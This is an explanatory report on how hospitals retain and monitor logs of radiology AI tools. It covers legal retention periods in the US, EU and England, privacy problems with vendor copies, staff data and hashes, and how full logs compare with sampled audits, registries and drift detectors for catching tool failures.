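HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to have "audit controls" that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information, but it does not list the details to record. A PACS log of who opened which study could satisfy the rule without including the AI's output or model version.

HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to documentation that the security rule requires, such as written policies and records of required assessments. The six years run from the date the document was created or the date it was last in force, whichever is later. HIPAA sets no general retention period for patient records. Lawyers disagree about whether the six-year period covers routine audit logs, and many hospitals keep these logs for six years to be safe.

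Other laws set retention periods for scans. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must keep radiology reports and images for at least five years. States can require longer periods. California requires hospitals to keep patient records, including X-ray films, for at least seven years after discharge. New York's general minimum is six years and Texas's is ten. The periods are usually longer for children's records.

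A separate federal rule requires a mammography facility to keep original mammograms and reports for at least five years, or at least ten if the patient has no further mammograms there. State law can extend either period. The rule does not mention AI marks, so it may not cover an AI tool's output.

The FDA mainly regulates the manufacturer, which has to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but they don't have to report malfunctions. If a tool silently stopped running for a week and nobody was harmed, the hospital would not have to tell the FDA.

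The FDA encourages closer monitoring of AI devices but does not seem to have a general rule that hospitals must log every run. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that manufacturers plan how to track a device's performance after sale, and in September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure performance in real use. FDA guidance is not binding, but the agency can set monitoring conditions for a particular device, so a hospital should check the terms of each tool's clearance.

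### What British law requires

The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 tightened the rules for manufacturers in Great Britain. The government made the regulations in December 2024, and they came into force on 16 June 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists gives their starting date as 1 October 2024, but that is when the IR(ME)R software inventory started. The difference affects which reporting rules applied to an incident in early 2025.

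The regulations require a manufacturer to collect and review information about a device throughout its life. The manufacturer must report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, and deaths within 10 days. These duties do not require a hospital to keep a log of its AI runs.

In England, the NHS Records Management Code of Practice covers how long scans are kept. A scan is generally kept for as long as the record it belongs to. Hospitals generally keep an adult's record for eight years after the last treatment, and a child's until the 25th birthday, or the 26th if the patient was 17 when treatment ended. They keep cancer records for 30 years, or for eight years after the patient's death. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same principles of minimisation and storage limitation.

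### How long each item has to last

The table gives the main periods for the four items an investigator is likely to want. Local rules can extend many of them.

| Item | European Union | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Set by each country: for example, 10 years for an adult's diagnostic X-ray in Germany | At least 5 years in Medicare hospitals, often longer under state law; mammograms 5 or 10 years | Usually 8 years after an adult's last treatment |
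| AI output | No general period of its own; follows the patient record if it belongs to it | Same | Same |
| Run log | At least 6 months once the AI Act duty applies | No specific period; HIPAA's 6 years may cover some entries | No specific period |
| Manufacturer's file | 10 years after the last device goes on the market | The device's expected life, and at least 2 years after its release for sale | At least 5 years after the last product is made, or 10 for a device sold under EU approval |

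The manufacturer's file holds design documents, test results and similar material about the product. It does not normally contain results for individual patients, so it can't replace a missing run log, even though it is kept for a long time.

The second row is the least certain because lawyers have not settled which AI outputs belong to the patient record. A hospital that treats an output as part of the record has to keep it for as long as the rest of the record. Otherwise, it has to choose a retention period and be able to defend it.

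The retention periods for scans and logs can also differ widely. A German hospital could keep a chest CT for ten years but delete the log after six months. In year three, an investigator could open the scan but would have to rely on the archived AI result for the version and threshold, if it included them.

### When the scan expires before the log

Suppose a man has a chest CT at an English hospital in January 2027. A lung nodule tool finds a spot in the right lung and scores it 0.46, but doesn't report it because its threshold is 0.50. The radiologist also reports no nodule. The man never goes back to the hospital.

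In January 2035 the hospital lawfully deletes the scan. It keeps its run log for 12 years to compare versions of the tool and answer late complaints. In 2037 another hospital finds advanced lung cancer in the man, who asks whether the first hospital missed it.

| Question | What the surviving log entry shows |
|---|---|
| Did the tool run? | Yes, on a named CT series |
| Which version and threshold? | Version 3.2, with a threshold of 0.50 |
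| What did it return? | No nodule, with an internal score of 0.46 |
| Why is the scan missing? | The retention period ended in 2035 |
| Was the spot a tumour? | Unknown |
| Would the current version have flagged it? | Unknown |

The entry has only a pointer to the scan, as Noori and colleagues propose, so once the scan is deleted, the pointer leads to nothing in this archive. The pointer may still help if the hospital had sent a copy elsewhere, because that copy may have the same DICOM identifier. If the entry also had a hash of the pixels, an expert could confirm that the copy matches what the tool received.

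For the same reason, the entry is still personal data after the scan has been deleted. The hospital would have to justify keeping details of the man's lungs four years longer than the images. Comparing versions is a reasonable purpose, but it requires only the score, version, threshold and scanner details. The hospital could remove the patient number and scan identifier in 2035, keep the rest and still compare versions, but it could no longer find the man's entry if he asked for it.

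Answering late complaints is a reason to keep both the scan and the identifiers in its log entry. The most useful policy would set the same minimum retention period for the scan and the entry, then remove the identifiers from the entry when the scan is deleted. Staff would need a way to exempt cases under investigation from both deletion and identifier removal.

### Copies at cloud vendors

A hospital that destroyed its only copy of a film could be sure the image was gone. Deletion is harder to confirm when the hospital sends a CT to a cloud tool, because the vendor may have a working copy, a backup, and another copy attached to a technical support request. The vendor may also use a separate cloud company, which has its own backups.

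Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles data on the hospital's behalf may use it only on the hospital's instructions. When the service ends, the vendor must delete or return the data, as the hospital chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. HIPAA similarly requires a contract under which the vendor returns or destroys the data if feasible. Neither law gives the hospital a technical way to check that no copies remain.

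A vendor that erases a scan an hour after analysing it protects privacy well, but if it erases the log at the same time, nobody can investigate an error the next day. The contract should set separate retention periods for the scan, the result, the log and the backups. The vendor could delete scans quickly if the hospital has the same images, but it should keep the log until the hospital confirms that it has received a copy.

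A hospital may also have two suppliers for one tool. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that the company running the platform, not the model's maker, may provide the audit trail and record incidents. It suggests asking who produces the monitoring data when several vendors are involved, and whether the supplier will provide the software version, device identifier and error logs for an incident report. A hospital should get the answers before signing a contract, because each company may blame the other after an error.

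### Monitoring a product and improving it

Vendors want a hospital's data both to meet their legal duty to monitor the product's safety and to train better models on scans and corrections. The law treats these purposes differently, even if the vendor wants the same files for both.

HIPAA lets a hospital disclose patient data to a manufacturer for work on the safety or effectiveness of an FDA-regulated product, including surveillance after sale. The hospital should disclose only the data needed for that purpose. If the AI failed to run, this might be the error message, the software version and the scanner settings. If it missed a bleed, the manufacturer may have a good reason to see the scan.

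Training a new product is harder to justify. A vendor working for an American hospital generally cannot use identifiable patient data to develop its own products without the patient's authorisation or another legal permission. If the contract allows, it can remove the identifiers and use the remaining data. In Europe, a vendor that decides to train its own model on the data becomes responsible for that use under the GDPR and needs its own legal basis, and the hospital needs one for handing over the data.

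Radiologists' corrections are especially valuable to a vendor. If a radiologist redraws 500 tumour outlines, the vendor gets expert training data that would have been expensive to buy. The hospital might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to the old model version when it investigates an error. Even if the vendor paid, the hospital would still need a legal basis for sharing the data, and it could face further restrictions if it sold identifiable data.

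Instead of sending the vendor every scan, a hospital could send weekly counts of runs, failures and rejected findings, then release individual cases when the counts look wrong. The vendor would miss some patterns this way, particularly if the best evidence was in the images, so the two sides should agree in advance on what triggers a review of individual cases.

The Royal College of Radiologists recognises that privacy limits can leave suppliers without full data on patients' ethnicity or deprivation. It recommends that hospitals and suppliers jointly analyse the groups for which data are available. A hospital could run the analysis on its own systems and give the supplier only the totals, as long as no group is so small that its total would identify a patient.

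### Logs that record staff

A film jacket might have the borrower's signature, but an AI log can record when a radiologist opened a result, when they dismissed it, and whether they later turned out to be wrong. Noori and colleagues want logs to identify clinicians by their professional or record-system number where possible. They also suggest the outcome field could include what a clinician did in the patient record after seeing the AI's output.

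*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk systems that people and AI operate together, because such logs do not show the unclear roles, poor handovers or weak oversight behind many serious failures. This is a fair point for imaging. If a tool flags a bleed and nobody acts for three hours, it may be because each doctor thought another had seen it.

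Data on which AI findings each radiologist rejects can easily become a performance record. Suppose one radiologist rejects 30 of 200 AI findings and another rejects 12 of 200. The first may be careless, or may read more scans from intensive care, where the tool makes more mistakes. A manager who saw only the rates, 15% and 6%, could draw the wrong conclusion. Radiologists who fear such comparisons, or lawsuits, could end up accepting findings they doubt.

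The GDPR protects staff as well as patients, so a hospital needs a defined purpose for recording staff behaviour. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, also has a say over technical systems that can monitor them. American privacy law generally gives employees less protection, although contracts and state law may add some.

Patients may also want the names of staff who viewed their records. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bank customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his account. He had no general right to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the bank had to take the employees' rights into account. The same rules would probably apply to a hospital in the EU, although national health law may give patients more access.

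Replacing names with codes helps, but coded entries can still identify people in a small department. If only one radiologist works on Tuesday nights, the time of an entry identifies that person. A hospital could show routine analysts only the week of each entry and keep the exact times in a restricted log. It should also decide who can reveal a name, for what reason, and whether the log can be used in disciplinary cases. Staff are more likely to give honest feedback if the hospital settles these rules before it turns the log on.

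### When removing names breaks the link to outcomes

A log is much more useful when it includes patient outcomes. Matching outcomes to the log depends on identifiers that privacy rules often require hospitals to remove before sharing data.

HIPAA has two ways to de-identify data. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, a method known as Safe Harbor. Safe Harbor covers record numbers, other unique codes, and every part of a date except the year. Here is what it would do to the invented nodule record, with dates added:

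| Detail in the log | After Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| Run on 14 March 2027 at 02:14 | Run in 2027 |
| Patient's hospital number | Removed |
| Identifier of the CT series | Removed |
| Version 3.2, score 0.46 | Unchanged |
| Biopsy on 20 November 2027 found cancer | Cancer found in 2027 |

The shared data can include the last row only if the hospital adds the biopsy result before it removes the patient's number. If the biopsy comes after the hospital has shared the data, the recipient cannot match the result to the run. If the dates had shown only the year, the researchers in Aberdeen could not have matched the jumps in Mia's recall rate to the scanner upgrades, although a field for the scanner's software version would have helped.

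A hospital can give each patient a random code, keep the key, and send later outcomes under the same code. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method permits this if the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose the key. HIPAA also allows a "limited data set", which can keep full dates but not names or record numbers. The recipient must sign an agreement and may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations, which include quality checks.

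In Europe, patient data that carries a code instead of a name usually remains personal data for the hospital that holds the key. It is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has a realistic way to identify the patients. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. A vendor that still has the original scans, with the names attached, would find it hard to argue that the codes prevent it from identifying the patients.

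### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

A hospital that erases a log record but keeps its hash, so that the hash chain can still be verified, may not have fully erased the record. Someone can guess what the record said, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match.

A short record is easy to guess from its hash. An NHS number has ten digits, and the last is calculated from the others, so there are at most a billion possible numbers. If a record contains only that number, a date in a known ten-year period, and "flagged" or "not flagged", there are about 7.3 trillion possible records. A fast graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so someone could try them all in about 12 minutes.

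A hospital can add a long random value to each record before hashing it. If it later erases the value along with the record, guessing the record's contents from the hash becomes impossible in practice. The hospital can then argue that nothing about the patient remains, but it can no longer use the hash to authenticate a copy of the record that turns up elsewhere.

A hash of a scan's pixels is almost impossible to guess, but anyone with a copy of the scan can calculate the same hash and find the matching entry. If the hospital has deleted the scan and the vendor hasn't, the hash may still identify a patient.

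European data protection authorities generally hold that hashing codes personal data but does not by itself make it anonymous. A hash is personal data if it is stored next to a patient number, but probably not if no index, random value or copy of the record survives. There seems to be no ruling on an AI log. Under American law, a hash calculated from a patient's record number does not qualify as a Safe Harbor code because it comes from information about the patient, so a hospital that wanted to share it would need an expert's determination.

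The root that a hospital sends to an outside witness is easier to defend because it depends on thousands of records, and the witness cannot realistically trace it to any one patient.

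## Does a full record find failures that samples and registries miss?

A hospital has to justify the personal data it keeps about its AI runs, so it should ask whether it needs a complete record. It could instead check a sample of cases a few times a year, or send its results to a registry that compares many hospitals. No published study seems to have compared how many failures a full log and a sampled audit find in the same tool. The evidence consists of audit protocols, experiments with drift detectors and a few documented failures.

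### The case for lighter monitoring

Some serious failures are large enough to show up in a small sample. Suppose a tool normally flags 10% of scans and a scanner upgrade raises that to 30%, much as happened in Aberdeen. A hospital that checks 50 scans and raises an alarm at ten or more flags would catch the change 96% of the time. If nothing had changed, the same rule would give a false alarm about 2% of the time.

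An audit also needs less patient data. The hospital can pull 200 results, compare them with the reports, keep the totals and delete the rest within weeks.

Even a hospital with a full log would probably review only a sample of it, because checking cases takes time. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reports that the AI and the radiology report disagreed for 13.2% of 3,113 people at health screening. At that rate, a hospital taking 50,000 chest X-rays a year would have 6,600 disagreements a year. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 550 hours.

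Many hospitals also have little monitoring in place. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common method was to compare past AI results with reports by hand, and most of the AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. A department in that position may benefit more from a simple audit this month than from a logging system in three years.

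A registry also lets a hospital compare its figures with those of other hospitals using the same tool. If the tool disagrees with 6% of reports at one hospital, staff cannot tell from that hospital's log alone whether 6% is unusual.

### How the pneumothorax audit works

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example protocol for auditing a tool that looks for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. In the first phase, called the silent or "shadow" phase, the tool runs but clinicians cannot see its results, so their reports are independent of it. In the second phase, the department repeats the audit once the tool is in clinical use.

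In the simple version, staff collect every X-ray the tool flagged over a set period and check the image and the report to see whether each flag was right. They also check whether emergency doctors had recognised the pneumothorax before the report arrived. This version cannot find a pneumothorax that the tool missed, because staff don't review the X-rays it did not flag.

The in-depth version covers those as well:

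1. Software searches the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax".
2. Staff match each report with the AI result.
3. Where the two disagree, someone reviews the case, ideally an expert radiologist, and decides which was right.
4. The department calculates the tool's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values.

In the shadow phase, the department can also calculate an "enhanced detection rate", the share of confirmed cases that only the AI found. If reviewers confirm 95 cases, including six that the AI flagged but the reports missed, the rate is 6 ÷ 95, or 6.3%.

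The College lets departments skip expert review if they only want to track a trend, provided they use the same method each time. This can detect a change in agreement, but it can't show whether the tool or its readers changed.

Its wider guidance is that departments should monitor people, process and product, a scheme from a 2025 paper by Dean and colleagues. Luis and colleagues describe Dean's own framework, at the diagnostics company Unilabs, as covering technical reliability and how readers interact with the tools. "Process" includes whether the AI analysed every relevant image. The pneumothorax audit doesn't cover this, because it sorts cases into true and false positives and negatives, and an X-ray that never reached the tool fits none of these categories.

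### When a rise from 3% to 8% could be chance

In the College's example, the AI and the humans disagree on 3% of pneumothorax cases in one audit and 8% in the next. The department then reviews the affected cases and monitors the tool more closely. The College lets each department choose its sample size, but in a small sample, a rise like this could be due to chance.

One way to test the rise is to pool the cases from both audits and split them at random into two equal groups. With 200 cases per audit, disagreements rose from 6 to 16. The second group gets 16 or more of the 22 disagreements in only 2.3% of random splits, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 cases per audit, 3% would be 1.5 disagreements, so the first audit must have had one or two, and the second had four. The second group gets four or more in 18% of splits if the first audit had one disagreement and in 34% if it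 had two, which is far too often to attribute the rise to the tool.

A full record can provide a firmer baseline. If the hospital already knows from thousands of cases that the long-run rate is 3%, only the second audit is uncertain:

| Cases per audit | Disagreements | Chance of such a rise if the baseline is one audit | Chance if the long-run rate is known to be 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 or 2, then 4 | 18% or 34% | 6% |
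| 200 | 6, then 16 | 2.3% | 0.04% |

These are the chances of seeing such a rise if nothing has changed. They are not the chances that nothing has changed.

A department would need about 325 cases in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 8% at the 5% significance level, according to the usual sample-size formula. If only X-rays that show a pneumothorax count as cases, and 1% of X-rays show one, each audit would need about 32,500 X-rays.

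Frequent audits also produce false alarms. A department that audits ten tools every quarter makes 40 comparisons a year. If each comparison has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, the department should expect about one a year even if every tool is stable.

### What Assess-AI compares

The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, automates much of this comparison. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals send it scan details, the AI result, the patient's demographics and the report text. Software at the hospital first helps remove identifying details, and the scan date is the only protected health information the registry requires. Bialecki specifies that only the hospital can link a coded case back to the patient.

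A large language model then reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported a brain haemorrhage. The College calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because it comes from the model's reading of the report rather than a radiologist's label for the case. The registry compares the answer with the imaging AI's result and shows the hospital its agreement rate beside the national rate and the rates at similar hospitals.

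Staff can then break the figures down by scanner or software version, before opening a disagreement on the hospital's own system to view the scan, report and AI output together (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026, *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*). The listed fees run from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of imaging locations and radiologists. Organisations new to the College's registries also pay $500 to join.

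The language model can misread reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders (2025) tested nine language-model agents on the reports of 29,766 head CTs to assess a triage tool. The best score was 0.78 out of 1, from Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

Small labelling errors still matter when real disagreements are rare. If the AI and the radiologists truly disagree on 3% of cases and the language model mislabels 2% of reports at random, the registry would show a disagreement rate of about 5%. Switching language models could therefore look like a change in the imaging tool, so the registry needs to record which language model produced each label.

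ACR (2026) announced a paper on the registry's technical framework in May and listed 12 supported uses, including pneumothorax, pulmonary embolism and breast density. The announcement describes the design but gives no performance results, and there seem to be no published figures on how many failures the registry has caught. Coombs and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which agreement falls after a scanner upgrade.

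### What automated drift detectors find

Software can look for changes in a tool's inputs or outputs without knowing any diagnoses, as it did for the blood test that Noori and colleagues describe. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed since deployment. The second tests whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital will tolerate:

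M(before) − M(after) > τ

Here M is a measure such as accuracy, and τ is the largest acceptable fall. If τ is two percentage points, a fall from 90% to 89% is acceptable but a fall to 85% is not. The second test needs correct diagnoses for recent patients, which are often late, expensive or missing. Dolin and colleagues argue for this approach but don't report a trial of it in radiology. They also cite a review that found a plan for post-deployment surveillance in only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

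The best real-world imaging example is a slightly older paper, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), which used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. Its detector combined features of the images with the outputs of a model that identifies 14 findings. It detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, while the model's overall accuracy score hardly changed. A hospital that followed only that score would not have known that its patients had changed. But because the score was stable, the alarm was a reason to investigate, not evidence that the model had got worse.

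The detector needed many images. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients, the detector found nothing with 500 images. With 4,000 images, it detected the change only once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might need months to take that many X-rays, and longer still if it examined only a sample.

Detectors can also raise alarms about changes that do not matter. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur and noise, to public chest X-rays and ran two public models on them. A detector that monitored the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of tests, and one that monitored the outputs did so in 52%. The team then altered the internal representation without changing the outputs. The first detector raised an alarm in all six of these tests,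 and the second in none.

A shift in the models' average output was the best predictor of error in their probabilities, which is one measure of harm. This is a good reason to log raw scores. However, neither model had passed the accuracy check the team set in advance, so the percentages may not apply to clinical products.

Luis and colleagues monitored the outputs of two commercial tools on 898 X-rays at one British site. For each finding, they used the patient's age and sex to estimate the chance of a positive result. They then kept a running score, known as a CUSUM, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. If the expected chance is 5%, the score for detecting a doubling rises by 0.64 with each positive result and falls by 0.05 with each negative one. At the expected rate, the negatives outweigh the positives, but if the odds double, the score tends to rise until it crosses a limit.

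The team found four signals, including one tool reporting a mass in the middle of the chest more often than expected. They set the limits to give each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so charts of 20 stable findings would produce about one false alarm. They had no diagnoses to show which signals were real. Some of the team work for the company that makes the platform.

Someone has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* with a triage tool whose outputs shift after a software update in week 6. An alarm follows in week 7, staff pause the tool in week 8 to fix the image preparation, and the outputs are back to normal by week 10.

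### Errors shared by the AI and the radiologist

Comparing AI results with reports cannot reveal an error that both contain. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax:

| | Radiologist reported it | Radiologist missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 80 | 6 |
| AI missed it | 9 | 5 |

Suppose the AI also flags 150 healthy patients, and the radiologists correctly report all of them as clear. Reviewers who examine only disagreements will confirm 95 pneumothoraces and calculate that the AI caught 86 of them, or 91%, when it actually caught 86% of all pneumothoraces.

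If the shared misses rose from 5 to 25 and nothing else in the table changed, the AI's true sensitivity would fall to 86 ÷ 120, or 72%, but the audit would still give 91%. Assess-AI would count the 25 misses as agreement, and a full log would record each one as "no pneumothorax".

Someone has to reread the X-rays to find these misses. If radiologists reread a random 500 of the 9,755 X-rays that both had called clear, they would have only a 23% chance of including at least one of the original five misses. With a log of raw scores, they could choose better by starting with X-rays that scored just below the threshold, but they would still overlook errors the AI was confident about.

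*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes an ensemble of models that monitors a brain-haemorrhage tool case by case, without waiting for radiologists to label scans. But if the ensemble and the tool were trained on similar scans, they may make the same mistakes.

The problem is worse if an AI reports normal X-rays by itself, because there is no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal.

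### Reports influenced by the AI

Once clinicians can see the AI's results, their reports are no longer an independent check on it. In the invented example, the AI and the radiologists disagreed on 165 X-rays. If the radiologists began to accept 30 of the 150 false flags, disagreements would fall to 135. The tool would seem to have improved, even though 30 more healthy patients would have a wrong report.

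*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared the AI's outputs for 650 chest CTs, taken from the PACS, with the radiologists' reports. The archive made this audit possible, but the 18 radiologists had full access to the AI's outputs when they wrote the reports, so the outputs may have influenced what they wrote.

At the site where Luis and colleagues saw readers accept more of the AI's results, their statistical model implies that the acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. None of the four readers changed enough to cross the limits the team had set.

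The shadow phase avoids this problem, but it ends when the tool goes into use. After that, the hospital depends on a log of the radiologist's first reading and the time of each step. Assess-AI is less suitable because, in Bialecki's 2024 specification, it accepts only final reports and requires the date of the AI analysis but not the time. For an emergency head CT, the analysis and the report will usually have the same date.

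A system that logs every run may still collect few user ratings. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that records the inputs, outputs, model version and clinician interaction for each run. Over 13 weeks, users rated only 14.9% of the reports it returned. They approved of 78.1% of those, but users who choose to rate a report may not be typical.

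### Rare findings and late outcomes

If 1% of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, a sample of 200 would contain about two. The department would learn very little if the tool caught both, because a tool that catches only 22% of pneumothoraces would still catch both 5% of the time. A full log of 10,000 X-rays would contain about 100 pneumothoraces.

For rarer findings, a registry is better than any single hospital's log. A hospital that sees a condition ten times a year needs a decade to collect 100 cases, while 50 such hospitals see 500 in one year. The registry can pool their results only if it covers the condition and records which model version each hospital used.

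A full record has an advantage over samples and registries when outcomes appear long after the scan. If a cancer appears three years later, a department that deleted its audit sample cannot go back to it, and the patient was probably not in the sample anyway. The four kinds of data that the Assess-AI registry collects do not include later biopsies, so the hospital would have to match those to the registry's coded entries itself.

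No method can avoid the need for outside information altogether:

| Problem | What a full record can supply later | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Error shared by the AI and the radiologist | The scan and the AI's raw score | A new reading or a later diagnosis |
| Report influenced by the AI | The order of events, and the first reading if the software saved it | A reading by someone who has not seen the AI result |
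| Rare finding | Every local case the tool analysed | Cases from other hospitals |
| Late outcome | The original output, version and threshold | Pathology results, a cancer registry or another hospital's records |

### Failures that hospitals traced

The failures at Mayo Clinic show that different problems need different amounts of data to detect. Besides the problem with the nerve-fibre tool, Cook and colleagues found that weekly runs of a prostate-outlining tool had dropped to zero. The scanners were still producing suitable images, but a change to the technical systems had stopped them from reaching the tool. Mayo already had an alternative and retired the prostate tool.

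An audit that samples AI results could not find this failure, because there were no results to sample. A weekly count would reveal it without any patient data, so the failure is a reason to count every run but not to store everything about each one.

Understanding the artery tool's failures required much more detail. The tool ran about 159 times a week and its average failure rate stayed below 5%, so a random sample of 200 runs would have contained fewer than ten failures on average. The team could also tell from the year of runs it pooled that the new scanner itself was not the cause, because the tool worked on some of that scanner's images. The team stopped sending the tool images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

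At the second site that Luis and colleagues studied, the platform had already deleted the raw data, so nobody can check whether the four signals from the first site also appeared there.

Some failures would not stand out even in a complete log. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an illustrative case in which a child with a brain haemorrhage waited several hours for a report. The hospital used an AI tool to move urgent head CTs up the reading list, but the tool was not approved for children. The radiographer noticed the haemorrhage but did not alert anyone, assuming the tool would.

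A log would have recorded a correct exclusion, and a comparison of AI results with reports would have left the child out. The on-call radiologist found the scan later in the shift. The department kept using the tool for adults and began moving every child's head CT to the top of the list.
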